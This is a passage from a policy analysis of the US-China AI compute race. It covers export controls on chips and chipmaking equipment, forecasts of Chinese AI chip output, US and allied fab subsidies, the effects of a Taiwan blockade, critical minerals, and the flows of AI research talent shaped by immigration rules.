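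Forecasts of self-sufficiency sound more impressive. Analysts expect Chinese accelerators to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. By IDC's count, Nvidia's share of the Chinese data centre market had already fallen to 34% in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 chips against Huawei's 572,000. The Nvidia figure is hard to reconcile with the company's near-zero data centre revenue in China, unless IDC counts older or weaker chips, or those that arrived through resellers. The brokerage Bernstein expects Chinese toolmakers to supply 52% of China's chipmaking equipment in 2028, up from 28% in 2026, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

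These are shares of a market, and a country can raise its own chipmakers' share just by importing less. If China bought no foreign chips, it would be 100% self-sufficient but have less computing power than it has today. Xu himself says Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand in China. Prices also suggest a shortage. Chinese makers raised the price of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months, an increase that CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) attributes to the cost of memory.

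### The argument that controls backfire

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called the chip controls a failure, and some researchers at Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, two Washington think tanks, have made similar arguments. They argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, force Chinese engineers to do more with fewer resources, and cost American firms revenue that would have paid for research. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang says of Nvidia's business that "in China, we have now dropped to zero".

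The broad export controls of 2022 likely sped up the switch to Chinese products, although Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before then. Kwang and Lee's *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* traces the drive to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan announced in 2015. But Chinese companies didn't have to share the government's goal. Six years into the plan, Chinese suppliers still had less than a tenth of their home market for chipmaking tools, and Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips. Chinese toolmakers now have over a quarter of their home market, so subsidies and controls together have achieved more than subsidies did before the broad controls.

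Having more customers doesn't let Huawei make more chips when the factories lack memory and machines. It already sells everything it can make. Extra demand raises its prices and profits, which may pay for better chips later, but Huawei can't use them to buy an EUV machine. McGuire calculates that three million Nvidia H200s, if sold to China in 2026, would provide more computing power than China could make in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Refusing to sell chips protects Huawei's market, but it also leaves China with much less compute for the next two or three years.

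The revenue claim is weak for AI chips. China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, but Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so it can sell other customers most of the chips it would have sent to China. This would change if the worldwide shortage ended.

### Do constraints make engineers more efficient?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese and American software developers before and after major US policy events, including the export controls. It counts how often people on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copy a project related to language models to work on it. After the events, Chinese-associated projects each gained 0.143 copies per week and American ones 0.012, a difference of about seven copies per project per year. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute,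 such as compressing models, after the 2022 controls.

The comparison with American developers removes trends that affected both countries equally, but not the effects of other things that happened in China at the same time, such as the government's campaign for open-source software. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Copying a project is also very different from building a better model or chip. The study slightly supports the claim about efficiency, but because it covers developers rather than chipmakers, it doesn't show whether SMIC or Huawei progressed faster because of the controls.

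Supporters and critics of the export controls both cite DeepSeek. The company reported that the final training run of its V3 model used 2,048 Nvidia H800s and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. To make up for the H800's slower links between chips, DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code that reserved part of each chip for communication. They also stored many numbers in eight bits instead of sixteen. Critics of the controls see this as a clear case of scarcity leading to invention.

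Supporters point out that the H800 was nearly as good as the H100 for most purposes, and that China could buy it only because of a gap in the 2022 rules. V3 therefore shows what a skilled lab can do with good American chips. The $5.6 million figure also leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a December 2025 paper.

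The supporters of the controls have the stronger argument. Scarcity probably pushed DeepSeek towards some of its methods, but the company published them, so American labs could use them on many more chips. An efficiency gain that both countries share doesn't change the ratio of their effective computing power. The controls would backfire in this way only if Chinese labs kept finding savings that American labs couldn't copy.

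### Selling machines is different from selling chips

A chip sold to China adds computing power for a few years, while a lithography machine can make chips for decades, and engineers can take it apart to learn how it works. John Moolenaar of the House committee on China argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market.

He is a sponsor of the MATCH Act, one of the bills that Congress may attach to the defence bill in December 2026. The act would end most of the remaining sales of DUV machines to China and, more importantly, stop the servicing of machines already there. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to match the American rules before Washington applied them to foreign machines containing American technology. Hindustan Times gives the period as eight months.

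A ban on new sales would come late. Chinese fabs already own 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as in late 2023, according to an estimate cited by Hindustan Times. CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The servicing ban would have a larger effect, because yields in Chinese fabs would start to decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. If the bill passed in December and allies complied on time, the decline would start between mid-2028 and early 2029.

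The argument that controls backfire is stronger for chipmaking machines than for chips. A Chinese fab that can't buy from ASML has to buy Chinese machines and help improve them. It might also hand its unserviced ASML machines to one of ASML's Chinese competitors, which could hire ASML's local staff and copy the designs. Losing Chinese revenue would also hurt equipment makers more than chip companies. ASML got 19% of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026, and Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China even more. They can't easily sell those machines elsewhere, and the money helps pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Beijing might also retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials.

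The MATCH Act's servicing ban seems likely to slow China, although Hindustan Times concludes that the act would do little to slow it. At five machines a year, Chinese firms would need 68 years to replace the 340 they have, and at 50 a year they would still need almost seven. The act would probably both reduce Chinese chip output and help Chinese toolmakers, with the reduction coming first.

### Chinese output in 2028 and 2032

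The ranges below are judgement-based estimates of all AI chips made in China, in H100-equivalents per year. "Looser" means China can buy foreign HBM and more DUV machines, but still no EUV machines. "Tighter" means the MATCH Act passes, allies go along with it, and less memory is smuggled in.

| Controls on equipment and memory | 2028 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 3 to 6 million | 20 to 60 million |
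| As in December 2026 | 1.5 to 3.5 million | 8 to 30 million |
| Tighter | 1 to 2.5 million | 3 to 12 million |

The middle estimate for 2028 starts from the 1 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory. Other Chinese firms would use about a third of that memory, which raises the total to about 1.5 million, and chips with slower or smuggled memory add to that. If export controls were looser, SMIC's capacity would limit production. Half of its 80,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 5.4 million AI chips. Tighter controls would make little difference by 2028 because of stockpiles and because yields take time to fall.

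The 2032 figures are much less certain. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes China will use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. A tenfold increase, which Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT, would give Huawei 7 to 10 million. If that doubled by 2032 and other firms added their share, China would be near the top of the middle range. Poor yields or trouble with LogicFolding could leave it near the bottom. The tighter range assumes Chinese toolmakers replace some but not most of the lost machines, and it would be too low if they quickly learned to copy ASML's DUV machines.

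Nvidia should produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If American buyers get 78% of them, the same share they got of all new compute in early 2026, they will add at least 13 times as much computing power as China makes, even under looser controls. So China's own chips can't reduce the present 8-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese computing power by then.

Controls on chipmaking equipment could make a large difference to who leads if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, but very little if it arrives by 2028. Suppose Nvidia's output only doubled between 2028 and 2032. American buyers would then add about 2.6 times as much computing power as China if Chinese output reached the top of its estimated range under looser rules, and at least 13 times as much under tighter rules.

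## What do fab subsidies in the United States and allied countries buy?

In normal times, a subsidised American fab does little for the American lead over China in AI computing power, because American companies already get most of the world's new AI chips without making them at home. TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips in Taiwan, yet 78% of the computing power added in early 2026 went to the United States. If Nvidia moves an order from Taiwan to Arizona, it gets the same number of chips at a slightly higher price, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays the same.

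A fab in Arizona can keep working if a blockade or a war cuts off Taiwan. It may also add to the world's supply when chips are scarce, and it may give the US government more bargaining power over countries that could otherwise withhold something the US needs.

### How governments pay for fabs

The CHIPS and Science Act, which the US Congress passed in August 2022, provides $39 billion to encourage companies to make chips in the United States. Most of the money goes out as grants, which the Commerce Department pays as a company meets agreed milestones, such as finishing a building or reaching a production target. The department can also make loans. TSMC's award was up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, according to Boursorama's *Trump va donner le coup d'envoi des travaux d'extension de TSMC*.

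For a large project, the act's tax credit is worth more than a grant. The credit originally let a company take 25% of the cost of building a fab off its tax bill, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. On a $30 billion fab, that is worth up to $10.5 billion, more than TSMC's grants for its first three Arizona fabs combined. The credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of its Arizona site on 4 December, possibly to meet this deadline.

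The Trump administration has also taken shares in companies in return for funding and threatened tariffs on imported chips. The threat costs the government nothing if companies respond by building fabs in the United States, but imposing the tariffs would raise the price American data centres pay for the chips they still import. Under a trade deal announced in January 2026, a Taiwanese company that is building an American fab can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff.

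### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, as part of a $12 billion site. The table shows the project's progress by December 2026. Its sources are Focus Taiwan, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

| Arizona fab | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
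| Second | 3 nm | Building finished, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm or newer | Machines due to arrive from September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | Not announced | Construction began in December 2026 |

The first fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production. The second will take nearly five, even though American customers persuaded TSMC to bring production forward from 2028. If Congress passed a new subsidy in 2027, the fabs it paid for would probably make few chips before 2032.

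How much TSMC will spend in the United States is uncertain. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, promised an extra $100 billion at a December ceremony, which could bring the total to $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). But formal statements from the company and the US government still gave $265 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion*). *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) reports that TSMC confirmed the lower figure.

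Even the $265 billion has no firm timetable. When analysts asked for one in July on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei replied that it would depend on the market and on customers. The sum is more than four times what TSMC planned to invest worldwide in 2026, and the company was also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan.

Arizona is also behind Taiwan in technology. Taiwan began making 3 nm chips in volume in late 2022, almost five years before Arizona will, and 2 nm chips in late 2025. The lag matters less for AI chips than for phones, because Nvidia doesn't use the newest process. Its Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process and its Rubin chips use a 3 nm one.

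The best public clue to TSMC's output in Arizona is Apple's order of 100 million chips in a year, reported in AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If these are phone processors of about 110 square millimetres, a wafer yields roughly 500 good ones, so the order needs about 200,000 wafers a year, or 17,000 a month. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm are also customers, according to WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*.

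Making chips in Arizona costs more than in Taiwan, but not much more. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. Lisa Su, AMD's CEO, said in 2025 that the company's chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. Even a 20% premium is small compared to the price of an AI chip. If a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 40 working dies the size of an H100's, the premium adds $100 per die, while a finished H200 sells for about $27,000. The extra cost therefore gives AI companies little reason to avoid American fabs.

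### Packaging and memory

AI processors made in Arizona need packaging before anyone can use them, and TSMC does most of its packaging in Taiwan. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant, according to Focus Taiwan. By December it had not announced when advanced packaging would start there, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *台積電美國新廠4日擴建典禮倒數 業界四大預測一次看* (2026).

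Other companies may start sooner. Amkor, an American packaging firm with a CHIPS grant, plans to start production in Arizona in early 2028. Intel can package chips in New Mexico. SK Hynix, which also has a grant, plans to stack HBM in Indiana from 2028, though the memory dies inside will come from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho.

A blockade of Taiwan before about 2028 would leave Arizona with AI dies that hardly anyone could package into finished chips. The CHIPS programme put most of its money into fabs, although packaging plants are cheaper and quicker to build. The next billion dollars would probably buy more protection against a blockade if it were spent on packaging.

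### Do subsidies add chips or only move them?

Wei told investors that the gap between supply and demand was "so big", and he expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030. If a subsidy increased the world's supply during such a shortage, American companies would get most of the extra chips, and China would get hardly any while export controls lasted.

But a subsidy to TSMC may only change where the company builds. TSMC decides how much capacity to add by comparing its customers' forecasts with the progress of their data centres. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that customers' forecasts add up to more than the true demand, so he lowers them. A grant does little to change demand, but it makes Arizona a better place for a fab that might otherwise have gone to Taiwan.

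Packaging was also the tighter limit in 2026. Wei said the shortage was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing method because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. Subsidies for a second supplier are therefore more likely to add to world supply than subsidies for TSMC are.

The effect on the lead would be small in either case. Suppose subsidies gave American companies 10% more new chips for a year. With the stock of compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the American stock would end the year 7% larger than it would have been without them. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that would lengthen the lead by about ten days.

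### Intel

Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge processors in its own fabs, and has been trying to win orders from other chip designers. The Biden administration awarded it up to $7.9 billion in grants for new fabs. A separate programme, Secure Enclave, which funds chipmaking for the government, added $3.2 billion. Intel had received about $2.2 billion of this by March 2025, when the Trump administration held back the rest, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarises reporting by WIRED.

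In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9% stake in return for the remaining $8.9 billion. Under the terms described in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), Intel received $5.7 billion at once and gets the Secure Enclave money as it does the work. The deal also generally requires the government to vote with Intel's board, and lets it buy more shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. The stake had fallen to 8.2% by October 2026, after Intel sold new shares in August, according to the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim (*ABD yönetiminin hisse ortaklığı Intel'in stratejik bağımsızlığını gölgeler mi?*).

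Critics call the deal extortion. According to company notes that emerged in a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned that he could not predict the consequences if the board refused. The Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) adds that a government that owns shares in one company puts that company's competitors at a disadvantage, and that officials are bad at picking which companies will succeed. Intel's lawyers reply that there was some negotiation and that the deal released the money immediately.

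The most important change for the supply of chips was that Intel and the Commerce Department dropped the construction and production milestones for the $5.7 billion. Under the old terms, the government paid for finished fabs. It now owns shares that may be worth far more than it paid, but the money no longer commits Intel to finishing a particular fab by a particular date. Before this change, in February 2025, Intel had already postponed its Ohio fabs to 2030 or later.

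The best defence of the deal is that Intel badly needed cash and couldn't build without it. If the money keeps a second leading-edge manufacturer operating in the United States, the deal may help more in a Taiwan crisis than another TSMC fab would, because Intel develops its own processes and doesn't rely on engineers in Taiwan. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on Intel winning AI customers. Intel's quickest contribution is likely to be packaging, which Ekonomim lists among the company's main areas of growth.

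### Japan, Europe and South Korea

Japan has made the boldest bet. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with no record of making chips, plans to start 2 nm production between October 2027 and March 2028. By June 2026, the Japanese government had committed 2.6 trillion yen, about $16.5 billion, to a single Rapidus fab, according to *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) on the Taiwanese site TechNews. That is two and a half times TSMC's American grants.

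Rapidus has few results so far. It made working 2 nm transistors in July 2025. But it has missed a target to show working SRAM, the fast memory inside every processor, by summer 2026, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). SRAM is much harder to make than a single transistor because each memory cell wires six transistors together, and a chip can need hundreds of millions of cells. The company says it is still on schedule.

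Rapidus's other problem is winning customers. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that in July the company had 60 potential customers but no firm order for large volumes. In Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026), one executive explained that customers hesitate because a company that left TSMC for Rapidus might not be able to go back if things went wrong. The optimistic view is that TSMC can't serve everyone, so small customers low on its priority list will need another manufacturer.

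TSMC's own fabs in Japan look like a safer way to get chips. The second will make 3 nm chips from 2028, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

The European Union passed its Chips Act in 2023, which planned €43 billion of public and private investment and aimed for 20% of world chip production by 2030. EU auditors reported in 2025 that the EU's share was likely to reach only 11.7%. Intel cancelled the programme's biggest project, a leading-edge fab in Magdeburg, the same year. TSMC's fab in Dresden will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry, so the programme adds almost nothing to the supply of AI chips.

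South Korea relies mainly on tax credits, which since 2025 have covered up to 20% of what a large company spends on chip plants. Samsung already makes 2 nm chips, and the country makes most of the world's HBM. Its chipmakers have little need for the credits. On the July call, Wei mentioned a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, and a company that profitable would probably expand without a subsidy.

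| | Public support | Leading-edge production | Packaging and memory for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion fund and a 35% tax credit | TSMC at 4 nm, and at 3 nm from 2027; Intel | Larger volumes from about 2028 |
| Japan | About $16.5 billion for Rapidus alone | Rapidus at 2 nm, planned for 2027–28; TSMC at 3 nm from 2028 | Some memory from Micron |
| European Union | Part of a €43 billion plan | No new leading-edge fab from the plan | Very little |
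| South Korea | Tax credits of up to 20% for large companies | Samsung at 2 nm | Most of the world's HBM |

### Would the fabs have come anyway?

Companies have announced far more investment than the US government has paid in grants, but that doesn't prove the grants caused it. In 2024 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that the United States would attract 28% of the world's chip investment between 2024 and 2032, compared with 9% without the CHIPS Act. That implies the act caused about two-thirds of the US investment. The association represents companies that receive the grants, so two-thirds is probably near the upper limit.

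Research on smaller subsidies gives much lower estimates. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of American state and local incentives in 2018 and concluded that they changed the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that received them. Those incentives usually cover a much smaller share of a project's cost than a 35% tax credit, so the CHIPS Act probably had a larger effect.

TSMC's behaviour fits something in between. It announced the first Arizona fab two years before the act, though it already expected federal help. At the time of its grant it planned to spend $65 billion, and it has since added $200 billion without announcing a new grant. Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC builds abroad because customers want it to and because it gets "a necessary level of government support", according to a transcript on SemiWiki. He later said the company gets support it doesn't announce.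 The larger tax credit and the tariff threats also came during this period, so it would be wrong to treat the extra $200 billion as unsubsidised.

A fair guess is that half of the new leading-edge capacity in the United States would have come without any subsidy.

### How likely is a Taiwan crisis?

Surveys show that many experts take the risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan seriously, but the surveys don't provide a usable probability. In an Atlantic Council survey from late 2024, 65% of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share who agreed with the prediction, and the average probability respondents had in mind could be much lower. In a survey published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in January 2024, about four in five American experts thought China was able to blockade Taiwan effectively, while only about a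 quarter thought it could invade successfully, but these answers don't show whether China intends to do either.

The calculations below assume a 1 to 3% chance each year, based on judgement, that something stops most of Taiwan's chip exports for many months. This implies a 6 to 17% chance of at least one such stoppage from 2027 through 2032, which is high enough to make insurance worth considering.

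### What would survive a blockade?

An AI chip needs a processor, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips companies can finish. Leaving out China's own production,

surviving share = min(wafers, packaging, memory),

where each term is the part of the world's capacity for that step that lies outside Taiwan, and "min" means the smallest of the three. Most HBM comes from South Korea, so memory shouldn't be the limit as long as ships can still reach Korean ports.

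The figures in the table are rough estimates. "Without" means without the subsidised plants in the United States and Japan.

| | Wafers outside Taiwan | Packaging outside Taiwan | AI chips that survive | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, with subsidised plants | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5 to 15% |
| 2028, without | 5% | 4% | 4% | 2 to 6% |
| 2032, with subsidised plants | 35% | 30% | 30% | 20 to 40% |
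| 2032, without | 10% | 15% | 10% | 5 to 15% |

TSMC apparently makes 200,000 wafers a year for Apple in Arizona. If it used them for AI chips instead, with 40 good dies on each, it could make about 8 million H100-equivalents a year. That is about 10% of the 78 million that American buyers might otherwise get from Nvidia in 2028. Arizona's 3 nm fab could add more, but limited packaging capacity would probably prevent it.

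The 2032 estimate relies on TSMC finishing most of what it has announced. In 2025, when its American plan was $165 billion, the company said Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips. The Boston Consulting Group similarly forecasts that the United States will have 28% of the world's advanced capacity in 2032, up from zero in 2022.

The subsidised plants would therefore save 6% of AI chip production in 2028 and 20% in 2032. If half of them would have been built anyway, the subsidies account for only 3% and 10%. The Arizona plants would also have trouble moving to newer processes if they lost contact with TSMC's research teams in Taiwan, although the company plans a research centre in Arizona.

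### Who gains if everyone loses Taiwan?

A blockade of Taiwan would help China relative to the United States in new chips. The United States would lose most of its supply, while China would keep most of its AI chip production because SMIC makes Huawei's processors in mainland China.

If China makes 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents in 2028, American buyers would normally add at least 22 times as much computing power. In a blockade, if 10% of production survived, they would add only two to five times as much as China. Without the subsidised plants, the two countries would be much closer, and China could come out slightly ahead. The plants would matter more by 2032. If Nvidia's normal output had doubled by then and China made 8 to 30 million H100-equivalents, the United States would add 1.6 to 6 times as much as China in a blockade with the plants, and 0.5 to 2 times as much without them.

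But the chips already installed in American data centres would keep running. Suppose that at the start of a blockade in 2028 the United States has 80 million H100-equivalents and China has 10 million. If China then adds 2.5 million a year, the ratio of American to Chinese capacity would fall from 8 to 7.0 after one year with the subsidised plants, and to 6.6 without them. After three years it would be 5.9 with the plants and 5.1 without them. The plants would help preserve the American lead, but the chips installed before the blockade would contribute far more to it.

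The American lead in months would probably increase at first, because slower growth lengthens a lead. China's compute would grow by only 25% in the first year, and with a threefold gain from better algorithms its effective compute would grow 3.75-fold instead of 12-fold. The lead would then be about 19 months, compared with 10 in normal times. Both countries would progress more slowly, and China would gain time to build better fabs.

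These estimates also leave out some of China's likely losses. In a blockade, it would probably lose its smuggled chips, the computing it rents in Southeast Asia and much of its foreign supply of parts for chipmaking machines. A blockade would be a poor way to win at AI, unless Chinese leaders expected transformative AI to be many years away. It would look better to them if they thought the United States was about to pull decisively ahead and wanted to prevent that.

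### What a fab in Arizona still imports

A subsidised fab removes dependence on Taiwan for one step in making a chip, but the fab still needs lithography machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and materials from China. According to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. China is also the largest producer of germanium.

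AI processors consist mostly of silicon. Gallium goes into power supplies and the lasers that send data between servers, and germanium goes into optical fibre. Rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China also dominates, go into the magnets and motors of chipmaking machines. A cut-off would therefore harm data centres and the construction of new fabs more than it would harm fabs that already have their machines.

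China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to tighter American chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025, after the two presidents agreed a trade truce. On 24 November 2026, three days before the suspension was due to end, China's Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that the extension applies to only one clause of the 2024 notice, and that the other clause, which bars exports to American military users or for military purposes, has remained in force throughout. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that exporters still need licences.

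American fabs therefore kept their access, but only for two months at a time. The trade truce and a pause on further Chinese controls on rare earths both end on 10 January. Washington was planning a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures over the American rule on renting chips abroad. Allies may have less protection. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reported that it was unclear whether Japan, which supplies much of the world's chipmaking material and hosts Rapidus, would get similar relief on rare earths.

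China's mineral controls limit how much bargaining power a fab can provide. The Straits Times credits the controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, and more fabs in Arizona would not have prevented that. More fabs might even increase China's leverage by raising US demand for the minerals.

Stockpiles would be a cheaper remedy. In recent years the United States has used only about 20 tonnes of gallium annually, excluding gallium in imported components. Even at $2,000 a kilogram, two years' supply would cost $80 million, a little over 1% of TSMC's grants. Rare earths are harder to replace because they come built into machines from many suppliers. TSMC is in early talks about equipment with fewer rare-earth parts, according to Observer.

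## How far can immigration rules shift AI talent, and with it the lead?

Immigration rules change who is in a country to use its chips, whereas subsidies and export controls change how many chips it has. Researchers find better algorithms, which are assumed here, as before, to triple every year what a given amount of compute can do. A country that attracts researchers from a rival should therefore improve its algorithms faster than the rival does. Over five years the effect on the lead is probably small, because the few thousand people who matter most can usually get a visa somehow and their ideas spread between countries.

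### Who counts as a top AI researcher?

Most figures on AI talent come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, sampled researchers whose papers NeurIPS accepted in 2022. An earlier edition did the same for 2019. NeurIPS accepts a fifth to a quarter of submissions, so MacroPolo treats these researchers as the top 20% of the field. It uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for their country of origin.

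The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from December 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) gives the earlier figures for where people work.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
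| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share who stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The Economist calculates that China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028 if the trend continues. The American share fell, but NeurIPS grew from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to more than 5,000 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of top authors roughly doubled in the United States over those six years and grew about twelvefold in China.

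The result also depends on how selective the measure is. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) covers ICLR, another leading conference, where most accepted papers appear as posters and only 4% of papers earn a talk. Chinese institutions had about 40% of the author affiliations on posters and American institutions about 30%, but these shares were reversed for talks. MacroPolo also found that the United States was by far the leading workplace for the top 2% of researchers in 2022.

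Conference papers are also a poor guide to who works at the leading labs, which now publish little. The Economist acknowledges this and adds that Chinese academics often need conference papers to get promoted. It therefore also looked at 483 people credited with OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution. Half the people on a leaked list of researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab were from China.

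American AI research depends heavily on people who studied in China. They made up 27% of the sampled authors at American institutions in 2019 and, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% in 2022. In 2025 the share was about 35%, as high as the share with an American first degree.

Stanford HAI defines "top" much more loosely. It uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people from their research papers, datasets and models. By this count, the United States had 220,520 top AI authors and inventors in 2025, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The data exclude China, so they can't show whether the United States or China is ahead.

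They do show a steep fall in migration to the United States. The net inflow (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of about 325 people in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These are averages over 12 months, so they appear to be monthly figures, which would put the full-year inflow for 2025 at about 310 people. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Some of the latest drop may come from a delay in the data, because a move shows up only once the person publishes something at the new address, but a fall this large probably reflects a real change.

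### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* reported an older study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

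The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, seems to have found the opposite. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people behind DeepSeek's first five papers, and an update (Hoover Institution, 2026) covers the 356 people behind seven papers. Of those who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China.

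The two results are compatible because the studies started from different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked where people in the United States went. The Hoover study started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so most of them were bound to be in China. Its 70.3% figure is not evidence that most Chinese researchers leave America, though people sometimes quote it that way.

Hoover found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. American visa rules could have affected them only by making an American doctorate less attractive. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

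The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad who had returned to China also rose, from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The 87% figure in the Carnegie sample comes from people who had mostly settled in America before relations worsened, and the next group may well be less likely to stay.

An average can also hide the few people who matter a great deal. Ten of the hundred researchers returned, and one of them was Yang Zhilin, who finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3.

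### American visa rules at the end of 2026

The H-1B is limited to 65,000 visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the limit. Companies enter their candidates in a lottery, which the Department of Homeland Security changed in early 2026 to favour high pay. A candidate at the highest of four wage levels for their occupation and area now gets four entries, while a candidate at the lowest level gets one. This helps AI labs that pay their researchers well and hurts start-ups that hire new graduates at modest salaries.

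In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B workers from abroad. By late 2026 employers did not have to pay it:

- A federal judge in Boston voided the payment in June 2026, in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)). In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, according to Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.
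- Trump extended the payment in September to 21 September 2027. Twelve days later a judge in California barred the agencies from enforcing it until they go through formal rule-making, as National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) explains.
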